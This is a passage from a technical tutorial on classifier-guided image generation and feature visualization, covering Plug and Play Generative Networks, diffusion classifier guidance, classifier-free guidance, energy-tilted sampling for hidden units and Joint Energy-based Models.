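In PPGN-h, a separate denoising autoencoder supplied R(h). It had seven fully connected layers, which narrowed from 4,096 units to 500 and widened again. It was trained to remove noise of about 10 percent of the mean fc6 activation. Larger networks did no better. The images changed faster than in PPGN-x, but they looked much like those of DGN-AM and similarly lacked quality and variety. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder had learned the distribution of codes poorly.

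They then noticed that they already had most of a better one. The generator turns a code into an image, and the lower part of AlexNet, the encoder E, turns an image back into a code. Together they form an autoencoder for codes:

R(h) = E(G(h))

If a code h is unrealistic, the generator G may still produce a fairly realistic image, and the encoder E returns the code of that image. The difference E(G(h)) − h then points from the unrealistic code towards a realistic one.

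In the next variant, Joint PPGN-h, they retrained the generator so that this loop would be a proper denoising autoencoder. During training they added noise to the image, to the fc6 code and to the activations of pool5, an earlier layer. The generator had to reconstruct all three and fool a discriminator, while the encoder stayed fixed. The search then moved much faster than in any earlier variant and produced better images.

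They removed parts of this training to find out which ones mattered. Without the discriminator, the pictures were blurrier. Matching pool5 activations gave better images than matching fc6 activations, perhaps because fc6 mostly records what a picture shows and not its details. The best images came from Noiseless Joint PPGN-h, a variant trained without noise and without the requirement to reconstruct the fc6 code. It produced the paper's main results, though it moved slightly more slowly than the version with noise.

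| Variant | Source of R | (ε1, ε2, ε3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Autoencoder for pixels | (1, 10⁵, 25.6) | Blurred, hardly moves |
| DGN-AM, as rerun for comparison | None | (0, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Good images, hardly moves |
| PPGN-h | Separate autoencoder for codes | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵) | Much like DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder, trained with noise | (10⁻⁵, 1, as in training) | Better images, moves fastest |
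| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder, trained without noise | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Best images, moves fast |

### Quality and variety in numbers

Nguyen and colleagues compared the best variant with real photographs and with AC-GAN, a GAN that generates images of a requested class. AC-GAN had produced the highest-resolution ImageNet images until then. They measured quality by Inception accuracy, the share of images that Google's Inception network assigns to the intended class. Inception is a different classifier from AlexNet, which guided the search.

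They measured variety with MS-SSIM, which compares the structure of two images at several scales. A lower average score across pairs of images from the same class means the images are more varied. The last column of the table shows how many of the 1,000 classes were more varied than the least varied class of real ImageNet photographs.

| Images | Size in pixels | Inception accuracy | MS-SSIM | Classes above the threshold |
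|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 0.10 | 999 |
| PPGN | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 0.23 | 829 |
| PPGN, shrunk | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 0.25 | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | not given | 847 |

Inception recognized PPGN's images far more often than AC-GAN's, and shrinking PPGN's images to the same size barely narrowed the gap. Some of this lead may come from PPGN's search, which directly raises one classifier's output. Patterns that do this partly carry over to other classifiers. But fooling images carried over much less well between different network designs, so this effect is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 45 percentage points.

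The evidence on variety is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues say a similar number of classes pass a variety threshold for PPGN (829) and AC-GAN (847), but those counts come from images of different sizes. At the same size, PPGN's count drops to 770. The threshold is also low, since a class passes if it is only a little more varied than the least varied class in ImageNet. When Nguyen and colleagues compared 60 random PPGN images of volcanoes with 60 random photographs, the photographs were much more varied.

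The table also has no row for DGN-AM, PPGN's predecessor, so the claim that PPGN's images are more varied is based on looking at the pictures, such as those of cardoons.

Some of the other displays use selected images. For "volcano" and "pool table", Nguyen and colleagues ran ten searches of 200 steps each and discarded every image that the classifier gave a probability below 0.97. The 400 images they drew at random from those that remained show volcanoes with one peak or two, dormant or erupting, by day and at night. This shows that the method can produce many kinds of image, but filtering by class probability changes how common each kind is. In the one-pixel model, only 23 percent of the images of class A would pass this filter, all of them on the side away from class B.

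### What restored the variety

PPGN's variety comes from the learned prior, not the noise term. When Nguyen and colleagues reran DGN-AM, they used the same generator, class weight (1) and noise weight (10⁻¹⁷) as in the best PPGN. The only difference was the weight on the learned prior, which was 0 in DGN-AM and 10⁻⁵ in PPGN. DGN-AM's search stayed on the same image for many steps, while PPGN's moved from one planetarium to the next.

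The density that the rule targets shows how small this noise is. Suppose that R(h) − h equals σ²∇log p(h) with σ = 1, the noise level used to train PPGN-h. Then the weights of the best variant give

q(h) ∝ [p(h)^(10⁻⁵) · p(y|G(h))]^(2 × 10³⁴)

With an exponent this large, a class probability higher by one part in 10³³ makes a code almost half a billion times as probable, so the rule amounts to optimization. For a class weight of 1, Langevin sampling would need noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, about 10¹⁷ times the 10⁻¹⁷ used here. Typical fc6 activations are around 10, and double-precision numbers of that size are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart, so adding noise this small usually leaves an activation unchanged.

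Nguyen and colleagues kept this noise because the procedure would not formally be a sampler without it. When they varied its size from 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹, larger amounts often made the images worse and did not reliably make the search move faster. They had expected the loss of quality because this generator had not been trained on noisy codes. Joint PPGN-h, which had been, tolerated more noise and moved a little faster, so noise may help a search whose prior was trained for it. But its training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training with noise.

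The formula also gives the classifier 100,000 times the prior's weight. In the one-pixel model, the same ratio moves the peak to x = 5.4, where the density of class A is about 1/14,000 of its maximum. Yet PPGN's pictures look natural. DGN-AM's did too, although DGN-AM had no learned prior over codes, so it must be mainly the generator that keeps the images realistic.

One likely reason that such a small prior has any effect is that the class gradient fades. As p(y|x) approaches 1, the gradient of its logarithm shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p(y|x), and at a probability of 0.99999 it is about 100,000 times weaker than at the start. In DGN-AM, the code then barely moves. In PPGN, the prior's influence becomes comparable to that of the class gradient and can move the code to other images that the classifier also accepts. This explanation fits the published weights, but Nguyen and colleagues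 did not test it.

They did vary the weight of the prior, starting from a real photograph of a planetarium and leaving the other two weights alone.

| Weight of the prior, ε1 | What the search did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stayed on one image |
| 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ | Moved from one planetarium to another |
| 10⁻³ | Drew images in a more abstract style |
| 10⁻¹ | Moved between generic images and ignored the class |

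The description of the abstract style comes from the notes to Evolving AI Lab's released code, *Plug and Play Generative Networks*, and refers to a search that ran through several classes. Bayes' rule explains why both terms are included, but Nguyen and colleagues found weights that worked by trial and error. They chose 10⁻⁵ because it gave the best and most varied images for many classes. The lab advises users who plug in another classifier to search for new weights.

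### Why does the search keep moving?

A fading class gradient explains how the prior can start the movement, but not why the movement continues. A search that climbs a fixed density with almost no noise and small enough steps must slow down and stop at a peak. On the paper's project page, Nguyen and colleagues called the fast movement "a bit weird and surprising".

One possibility is that the search does not climb any density. Imagine arrows on a flat surface that all point clockwise around a centre. A point that follows them circles for ever, and no landscape has these arrows as its uphill directions, since nobody can walk uphill all the way round a loop and arrive back at the start. An autoencoder also attaches an arrow, R(x) − x, to every input. These arrows are the gradient of some function only if

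∂R_i/∂x_j = ∂R_j/∂x_i

for every pair of inputs i and j. In other words, a small change to pixel j must affect the reconstruction of pixel i exactly as much as the same change to pixel i affects the reconstruction of pixel j.

Alain and Bengio note that nothing in the training guarantees this. They could guarantee a gradient only when the encoder and decoder shared weights, but in their own experiments with a simple autoencoder, separate weights gave better results. Im, Belghanzi and Memisevic (2015), in *Conservativeness of untied auto-encoders*, showed that shared weights are sufficient but not necessary. They also measured how nearly trained autoencoders meet the condition for a gradient, which is that the table of all the derivatives ∂R_i/∂x_j must be symmetric. In autoencoders trained on MNIST digits, the symmetric part of the table made up 95.1 to 99.1 percent of its total squared size,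 compared with about 50 percent for a table of independent random numbers.

These results are reassuring for small autoencoders near their training data, but the PPGN loop is very different. Im and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of 500 units. The PPGN loop consists of a deep generator and most of a classifier, and in the best variant it was not trained to reconstruct or denoise codes, so the theorem about denoising doesn't cover it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it still acts like a denoiser, because adding noise of up to 20 percent of the mean activation to the code of a real photograph hardly harmed the picture. This supports a pull towards realistic codes, but it does not show that the pull is the gradient of log p(h) or of any other function. If it isn't the gradient of any function, the density q(h) above does not exist, and the rule has no target distribution to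 sample from.

A search could keep moving without noise because the arrows circulate, or because its steps, taken at a constant learning rate, are too large for it to settle on a narrow peak. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, but the class step alone cannot be the cause, because DGN-AM had the same class step and stayed where it was. In either case, the search is not guaranteed to visit each kind of image as often as that kind occurs in the class. If ten out of a hundred PPGN images of volcanoes were night scenes, that would not show that night scenes make up a tenth of p(x|volcano).

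### Other classifiers, and fooling images again

Nguyen and colleagues also kept the generator trained on ImageNet and replaced the classifier with an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene. The method produced realistic images of alleys and hotel rooms, although the generator had never been trained on these classes. DGN-AM could already do this, so the result is stronger evidence about the generator than about the learned prior over codes.

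They also searched for images that excite single units inside AlexNet. One unit in its fifth convolutional layer was already known as a face detector. The images for it included human faces from several angles, dog faces, masks and a house whose windows resembled eye sockets. This variety is more informative than one typical face because it suggests inputs on which the unit may respond by mistake.

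In a further test, Nguyen and colleagues filled in a missing 100-by-100-pixel square in a photograph. The method usually supplied the right kind of content, such as the missing part of a bird, but the edges often did not match the surroundings. They attribute the mismatch to the fc6 code, which mainly describes the overall structure of an image. Adding a term that penalized mismatches around the square improved the fit.

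The clearest failures came when they replaced the classifier with a captioning network, which estimates the probability of a sentence given an image. Searching for an image that made a chosen sentence probable turned the network into a text-to-image system with no further training. It produced a red car and a blue car in the right colours, but its images for "people" and "giraffe" were poor. Neither is a category in the generator's training set, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the method produced reasonable images for "woman" and "tarmac", which aren't categories either.

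Some of these searches returned fooling images again. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three possible causes. The gradients from ten to fifteen words may conflict. The captioning network may be especially easy to fool. And the gradient has to pass through both AlexNet and the captioning network, which may weaken or distort it. The generator had evidently produced unrecognizable images from some codes, and the learned prior had not kept the search away from those codes.

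## Diffusion models as the prior, and units that have no probability

The Plug and Play networks learned their prior at one noise level or with no noise. Neither is ideal for a search that starts from random pixels, because a denoiser trained with little noise is unreliable on such inputs and one trained with a lot of noise blurs the density. A diffusion model avoids this trade-off by learning the score at many noise levels and using those scores in order, from the noisiest level to the cleanest.

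### A score for every noise level

Training takes a photograph x₀, picks a noise level t at random and mixes the photograph with static:

x_t = a x₀ + √(1 − a²) ε

Here ε is random static with variance 1 in every value. The number a depends on the noise level and runs from 1 for the clean photograph down to almost 0 for pure static. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict ε by minimizing the squared error. As with a denoising autoencoder, the best possible prediction is an average, in this case of all the static that could have produced x_t. It gives the score directly:

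∇log p_t(x_t) = −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − a²)

where ε_θ is the network's prediction and p_t is the density of photographs with that much noise.

Starting with high noise and gradually reducing it also helps prevent mode collapse. In the class with two kinds of image, centred on +1 and +5, noise with a = 0.1 moves the centres to 0.1 and 0.5 while each kind keeps its variance of 1, so the low-probability valley between them disappears. A sampler can then settle on one kind gradually as the noise falls, without crossing a valley. With exact scores and small enough steps, it produces each kind in the right proportion.

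### Adding the class gradient

Bayes' rule holds at every noise level, so the prior and class gradients add up as before:

∇log p_t(x_t|y) = ∇log p_t(x_t) + ∇log p_t(y|x_t)

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, made this sum work on ImageNet. They call the method classifier guidance. At each step, the diffusion model supplies a normal distribution for the next, less noisy image, with mean μ and variance Σ. Guidance multiplies this distribution by the class probability. Over a small step, the logarithm of the class probability is nearly a straight line with some slope g, so for a single pixel the exponent becomes

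−(x − μ)²/(2Σ) + g(x − μ) = −(x − μ − Σg)²/(2Σ) + constant

Conditioning on the class shifts the mean by Σg but doesn't change the variance. So each step has the prior, class and noise terms of the Plug and Play rule, but the diffusion model sets their relative sizes.

The class gradient has to come from a classifier that copes with noisy images. In the one-pixel model, this kind of noise shrinks the class means from ±1 to ±a and leaves both variances at 1, so the correct classifier is

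p_t(A|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ax))

An image at x = 2 belongs to class A with probability 0.982 if it is clean, 0.881 if a = 0.5 and 0.599 if a = 0.1. A classifier trained only on clean images would output 0.982 in all three cases. At x = 0 with a = 0.1, its gradient would be ten times too large. A real network may do worse, since a very noisy photograph is unlike anything in its training set.

Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained new classifiers on photographs noised in the same way as the diffusion model's training images. This solves the problem of generating images, but it doesn't help someone who wants to study an existing classifier, because the new classifier is a different network.

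### Fidelity against variety

In theory, adding the two gradients without scaling either one gives samples from p(x|y). When Dhariwal and Nichol tried this with a diffusion model trained without labels, the classifier gave the intended class, corgis, a probability of about 50 percent, but the pictures did not look like corgis. Multiplying the class gradient by a guidance scale s of about 10 raised the probability to nearly 100 percent and produced convincing pictures of corgis.

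The table shows their results for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, so it measures fidelity. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones, so it measures variety. A lower FID is better.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | No guidance | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
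| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | No guidance | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Strong guidance makes the images more convincing but less varied. A model trained with labels already samples from p(x|y), so guidance at scale 1 applies p(y|x) a second time. This combination gave the best FID in the table. BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN for ImageNet, had an FID of 6.95 and a recall of only 0.28. Its samples lacked some kinds of image that the guided model produced, such as single flamingos and close-ups of ostrich heads.

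Dhariwal and Nichol note that multiplying ∇log p(y|x) by a scale s gives the gradient of log p(y|x)^s, so a scale of 10 corresponds to weighting the class term ten times as heavily as the prior in the Plug and Play rule. They report that raising the scale this far did not produce adversarial examples.

However, the sampler draws exactly from p(x)p(y|x)^s only when s is 1. The class probability of a noisy image is the average over the clean images it could have come from. Suppose there are two equally likely clean images, with class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. For s = 2, exact sampling would need the average of the squares, 0.41, but guidance uses the square of the average, 0.25. No simple formula gives the distribution that guidance produces, so the scale s is best understood as a setting that trades variety for fidelity.

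### When classifier gradients point the right way

The failure at scale 1 raises the question of how accurate the class gradient is. Training rewards correct probabilities, but guidance uses their slope. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, prove that a classifier can have nearly perfect probabilities and badly wrong gradients. They add a fine ripple to the correct classifier:

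p̂(y|x) = p(y|x) · (1 + sin(n x₁)/n)

where x₁ is the first pixel value. As n grows, the ripple gets lower and narrower. Its height is 1/n, but its slope stays at about 1.

They simulated this with 50 input values and raised n from 10 to 1,000. The excess cross-entropy, the loss above the lowest any classifier could reach, fell from about 2×10⁻³ to 2×10⁻⁷. The mean squared error of the gradient stayed at 0.343, about twice the mean square of the true gradient. With ripples of height 1/√n, the excess loss still fell by a factor of ten, while the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300. The core mathematical problem with fine patterns in activation maximization is that a ripple with a negligible effect on the loss can dominate the gradient.

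Sahu and colleagues also prove a positive result. Noise smooths the true class probabilities, which limits how steep and how curved their logarithms can be. If the classifier obeys the same limits and its excess loss is δ, the mean squared error of its gradient is at most of the order of

d√δ / (σ² p(y))

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of pixel values, σ² is the variance of the noise and p(y) is the share of class y. Because of the square root, a classifier with a hundredth of the excess loss gets a guarantee that is only ten times tighter. They show that, in general, no bound can shrink faster as δ falls.

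The theorem is unlikely to apply to ImageNet classifiers. It requires δ to be at most p(y)²/2, which is 5×10⁻⁷ for one of 1,000 equally common classes, and no practical classifier of photographs is likely to be that close to perfect. Sahu and colleagues also acknowledge that typical deep networks may violate some of the smoothness conditions.

They advise choosing classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy, and they tested this advice on handwritten digits. They trained two networks that differed only in their nonlinear functions. One used smooth curves and the other used functions with sharp corners, such as ReLU. Their accuracies on noisy digits were 86.7 and 86.1 percent, and their losses were practically equal. A third classifier recognized more of the digits generated with guidance from the smooth network. The result supports the theory, but it comes from one pair of networks on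 a very simple dataset.

### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, avoid the classifier's gradient altogether. They train one diffusion model both with and without labels, by leaving out the label at random during training. The model can then estimate two scores, and Bayes' rule turns their difference into a class gradient:

∇log p_t(y|x_t) = ∇log p_t(x_t|y) − ∇log p_t(x_t)

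Sampling adds s times this difference to the score without a label. Increasing s again raises fidelity and reduces variety. Simpler attempts to get the same effect, such as scaling the whole score or adding less noise during sampling, had not worked.

This approach has become a popular alternative to classifier guidance. It needs no second network because the class gradient comes from the image model itself, but this also means it can't help someone understand a particular classifier.

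### The closest distribution with a given activation

So far we have considered classes, for which a classifier gives a probability. A unit inside a network has only an activation s(x), which may be 3 for one photograph and 16 for another. No formula turns these numbers into p(y|x), so the joint model gives no rule for combining them with an image prior.

Zhou and colleagues, in their preprint of May 2026, propose a way to do it. They look for a distribution q of images that excites the unit to a required average level m and otherwise stays as close as possible to natural images. They measure closeness by the KL divergence:

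KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) dx

which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Among all distributions whose average activation is at least m, the one with the smallest divergence is

q_β(x) = p(x) e^(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the activation counts. It is zero if natural images already reach the required average, and it grows with m.

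The proof takes only a few lines. From the formula for q_β, log(q_β(x)/p(x)) = βs(x) − log Z. Therefore any distribution q satisfies

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β E_q[s] − log Z

where E_q[s] is the average activation under q. The first term on the right is never negative, and the second is at least βm. So no permitted distribution can have a divergence below βm − log Z. If β is such that q_β has an average activation of exactly m, then q_β reaches this limit, and any other distribution is farther from p.

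For a class, the formula leads back to the joint model. With s(x) = log p(y|x) and β = 1,

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(log p(y|x)) = p(x) p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y)

So the class-conditional distribution is the least unnatural way to reach a certain average log probability. For a hidden unit, no value of β is special in this way, so the researcher has to choose the required activation. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's output and halving its outgoing weights would leave the network's behavior unchanged but halve the β for the same set of images.

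### Hard thresholds and the limit of large β

An alternative is to keep only images that activate the unit above a threshold, as people do when they look at the photographs that activate it most. Suppose the activation follows a standard normal distribution over natural images and we want an average of 2. The tilted distribution q_β shifts the bell curve so that it is centered at 2. To get the same average, a threshold has to be about 1.57, which keeps 6 percent of images.

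| | Tilted distribution | Hard threshold |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from natural images | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Samples with activation below 1.57 | 33% | 0% |
| Samples with activation from 1.57 to 2.07 | 19% | 67% |

Two thirds of the images above the threshold only just pass it. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the selection fragile, since raising the threshold slightly replaces many of the examples. They confirmed the pattern in a two-dimensional model with four clusters. At the highest of three activation levels, a small increase in the required average changed the hard selection almost twice as much as the tilted one, and the gap was much smaller at the lowest level.

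The tilted distribution has the lower KL divergence because it is the solution to that minimization problem, but it includes some images that excite the unit only weakly. Someone who needs every example to excite the unit strongly may still prefer a threshold.

As β grows without limit, the image prior stops mattering and q_β concentrates on the images with the highest activation. This is unconstrained activation maximization if q_β ranges over all possible images, and selecting the photograph with the highest activation if it ranges over a finite collection of photographs. Both methods are therefore extreme cases of the same formula, and neither gives typical samples.

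### Searching for a prompt

The formula specifies a distribution but not how to draw images from it. One approach is to keep a text-to-image diffusion model fixed and search for a prompt whose images excite the unit.

DiffExplainer does this with "soft" prompts. A text-to-image model turns each word of its prompt into a list of numbers. DiffExplainer starts from a phrase such as "photo of" and adds a few lists that need not correspond to any word. It generates an image, measures the activation and carries the gradient back through the whole diffusion process to the lists. The resulting prompt can be very effective, but it isn't readable as text.

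Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, come from largely the same group and restrict the search to real words:

1. BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, receives a sentence with gaps. A learned list of numbers in front of the sentence steers its choices.
2. A technique called Gumbel-softmax picks one word for each gap while still letting gradients pass through.
3. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, draws the completed sentence.
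4. The studied classifier processes the image. The loss is −log p(y|x) for a class and −s(x) for a hidden unit.
5. The gradient travels back to the learned list, the only part that changes.

In early tests, the gradient was too weak by the time it reached the list. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore keep a record of the words that have worked best on average and also train BERT towards choosing them. Finally, they use a model that handles both images and text to look for patterns in the generated pictures and write a report on what the classifier relies on, including possible biases.

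The DEXTER paper reports that the method outperformed earlier ones at explaining whole classes and describing biases, without access to any training data. In a study, 100 people compared pictures from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with heatmaps that marked the important regions of ImageNet photographs. They more often found a resemblance in meaning or context for DEXTER, and in shape, texture or colour for DiffExplainer. They reported no resemblance at all less often for DEXTER. The difference in the kinds of resemblance makes sense because words name objects and settings well but describe textures poorly.

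### Guiding the image directly

Zhou and colleagues dispense with prompts. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, adapts diffusion posterior sampling, a method for reconstructing images from incomplete measurements. At each noise level it does the following:

1. The diffusion model estimates the clean image x̂₀ behind the current noisy image.
2. The studied network processes x̂₀, which gives the activation s(x̂₀).
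3. Backpropagation carries the gradient of s(x̂₀) back through both networks to the noisy image.
4. The sampler takes its ordinary step to lower noise and adds β times this gradient, multiplied by a step size.

The studied network receives a denoised estimate instead of the noisy image, so it doesn't need to be retrained. However, the resulting gradient is approximate. The exact class or unit gradient depends on the average of e^(βs) over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, whereas EnergyDPS uses the activation for the average of those images. The one-pixel model shows the size of the error for class A at x = 0 and β = 1.

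| Share of the image, a | Exact gradient | Clean classifier on the noisy image | Clean classifier on the denoised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

At high noise, denoising the image first removes most of the error, though the gradient is still twice as strong as it should be. At low noise, it doesn't help here. Zhou and colleagues prove that a sampler with the exact gradient would draw from q_β, and they describe EnergyDPS as a practical substitute. Another method trains an extra network to learn the correction, but it would need a new network for each unit and each β, which is too much training for thousands of units.

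In practice, they also switch off the guidance whenever the activation exceeds a cap, which is equivalent to replacing s(x) with the smaller of s(x) and the cap. With a large β, the target then approaches the distribution of natural images whose activation is above a hard threshold, which is the distribution they argue against in their theory.

### A test on 100 features

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network trained without labels. Single units in such networks often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers instead studied features, which are patterns learned by a second network called a transcoder. They trained the transcoder to rebuild one layer's activations from a large dictionary of these features, using only 64 at each position. Each feature has its own activation.

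They chose 100 features at random from those with high activations and compared EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer and MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in the image and adjusts only the phases. They tuned all three methods to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activate each feature most strongly. The pictures therefore show each feature near its extreme, and the required average activation is far above the feature's usual level.

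QualiCLIP and NRQM measure image quality automatically, and higher values are better. Four people also rated sets of four pictures without knowing which method produced them. A rating of 1 means the pictures share no visible concept, and 4 means they share a very clear one.

| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.92 |
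| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.95 |

On NRQM, EnergyDPS scores about the same as DiffExplainer and much better than MACO, although the preprint's text reverses this comparison. Good image-quality scores are unsurprising for a method that samples from a model of photographs.

The human ratings are more informative, because the raters judged whether the pictures convey a common idea. All four rated EnergyDPS highest, but by very different margins. One gave it an average of 2.90 against 2.77 for MACO, and another gave it 3.57 against 1.02. Combining the four raters' averages gives 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. This does not quite match the published summary, which also has EnergyDPS first but puts DiffExplainer ahead of MACO. Two AI models that rated the same pictures also preferred EnergyDPS.

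These ratings don't measure whether people understood the feature correctly. A prediction test like the one Fel and colleagues ran for MACO would show whether the clear pictures from EnergyDPS also help people predict what activates a feature.

### Can a prompt express every feature?

Zhou and colleagues charge that prompt methods work well for classes, which have names, but poorly for features that no phrase describes. The identity from the proof gives this charge a precise form. If a prompt produces a distribution q with an average activation of at least m, then

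KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β)

The last term is the extra distance from natural images that results from using a prompt. It is zero if some prompt produces q_β, so the inequality alone does not show that prompts fail. Whether they fail depends on how well prompts can approximate q_β for real features.

The evidence against soft prompts is mixed. DiffExplainer almost matched the other methods' activations over the 100 features. On feature 9863, which seems to respond to wing-like patterns, it reached an activation of 16.5, compared with 15.8 for EnergyDPS. Soft prompts can activate these features, but the pictures they produce look less clear and natural. The generator may be part of the reason, because DiffExplainer needs a text-to-image model, while EnergyDPS used a model trained on ImageNet, the dataset the features came from.

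In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second term to EnergyDPS that rewarded agreement with a fixed caption. As they strengthened this term, the agreement rose from 4 to 41 and the content of the pictures changed completely, yet the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Very different images can produce a strong activation, so a caption can determine most of what appears.

The case against prompts made of real words is stronger. On feature 9863, DEXTER's best result reached an activation of only 1.4, about a tenth of the other methods' activations, and Zhou and colleagues say it often failed to hold the activation they wanted. But they show the result for only one feature, and they ran a competitor's method on a kind of unit that was not its main target. Carnemolla and colleagues had tested DEXTER mainly on classes and on units just before a classifier's output, which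 are much closer to things people have words for.

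## Classifiers that contain an image model of their own

Every image prior so far has come from outside the classifier, as a penalty, a denoiser or a diffusion model. But some researchers have produced recognizable pictures with a classifier alone. Most trained the classifier differently, while one pair changed only how the search stores the image. These cases seem to contradict the rule that a classifier contains no p(x). The explanation starts with a part of the logits that ordinary training does not determine.

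### The free offset

Add the same number g(x) to all the logits of an image, where g can be any function of the image. The softmax then gives

e^(z_y + g(x)) / Σ_j e^(z_j + g(x)) = e^(g(x)) e^(z_y) / (e^(g(x)) Σ_j e^(z_j))

= e^(z_y) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The class probabilities and the cross-entropy loss stay the same for every image. But the gradient of the logit changes from ∇z_y to ∇z_y + ∇g, which can point in any direction because g is arbitrary.

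Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed what this means for methods that explain a decision by marking the pixels where the logit has a large gradient. Someone could change such a map at will without changing any prediction, so Srinivas and Fleuret call individual logits and their gradients meaningless on their own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. After a small alteration to the network, heatmaps computed from the logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

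The offset does not affect the gradient of log p(y|x). But Srinivas and Fleuret also show that this gradient can change a lot while the loss hardly changes, as with the fine ripples that Sahu and colleagues studied.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax and rearranging shows what a search on the logit does:

z_y = log p(y|x) + log Σ_j e^(z_j)

The second term, the log-sum-exp of the logits, depends on the image but not on the class. It has the same position as log p(x) in the joint model. Ascent on a logit is therefore always ascent on the class probability times some image prior, but in an ordinary classifier that prior is untrained. The one-pixel model shows the effect of different offsets.

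| Offset g(x) | Logit of class A | Log-sum-exp | Where ascent on the logit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | log(e^x + e^(−x)) | Never |
| −x²/2 | x − x²/2 | log p(x) + constant | 1 |
| −log(e^x + e^(−x)) | log p(A\|x) | 0 | Never |

All three rows describe the same classifier. In the first row, the implied prior increases towards both extremes, which makes the problem worse. In the second, the gradient of the logit is 1 − x, as in the joint model.

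This resolves the apparent conflict with the advice to follow log p(y|x) rather than the logit. That advice holds for ordinary classifiers, whose log-sum-exp is a by-product of training. If a classifier is trained so that its log-sum-exp equals log p(x) up to a constant, its logit equals log p(x,y) up to the same constant and already includes the prior. Adding the true prior would then count it twice, and the search would end at 0.84.

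Srinivas and Fleuret asked why logit gradients in ordinary networks look orderly when they could be anything. They hypothesized that the implied image model happens to resemble the real distribution of photographs. To test this, they trained networks so that the gradient of the logit would match the score of the data. Their training term compares the logit of a photograph with the logit of the same photograph plus a little noise, and favours networks in which the noise lowers the logit. On CIFAR-100, improving the match made the gradient maps more structured and more informative, but reduced accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 percent. Worsening the match made the maps less structured and less informative. The experiment supports a link between the implied image model and the look of the gradients, but it is still a conjecture that ordinary training produces some of this match by accident.

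### Training the logits to carry p(x)

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, put the free offset to use. They define

p(x,y) = e^(z_y) / Z and p(x) = Σ_j e^(z_j) / Z

where Z is the total over all classes and all possible images. Nobody can compute Z, but it is the same for every image, so it drops out of any search over images. Dividing the first formula by the second gives back the ordinary softmax. They call the result a Joint Energy-based Model, or JEM.

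The architecture of the network stays the same and only the training changes. The objective is

log p(x,y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

and the first part is the usual cross-entropy. For the second part, write F(x) for the log-sum-exp and θ for the weights. Then

∂log p(x)/∂θ = ∂F(x)/∂θ − E[∂F(x′)/∂θ]

where the average runs over images x′ drawn from the model's own p(x). Training raises F at photographs and lowers it at the model's samples, and the two effects cancel once the samples are distributed like photographs. Each training step therefore needs fresh samples, which Grathwohl and colleagues get as follows:

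1. Take an image from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples or, 5 percent of the time, start from random pixels.
2. Take 20 steps along the gradient of F, with a step size of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.
3. Lower F at the result, raise it at a photograph, and add the cross-entropy gradient.
4. Put the new sample into the buffer.

By the formula for unequal weights, a sampler with these values targets p(x) raised to the power 20,000, so it behaves much like plain ascent. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the step size and the noise separately biases the sampler, but they accept this because it makes training faster.

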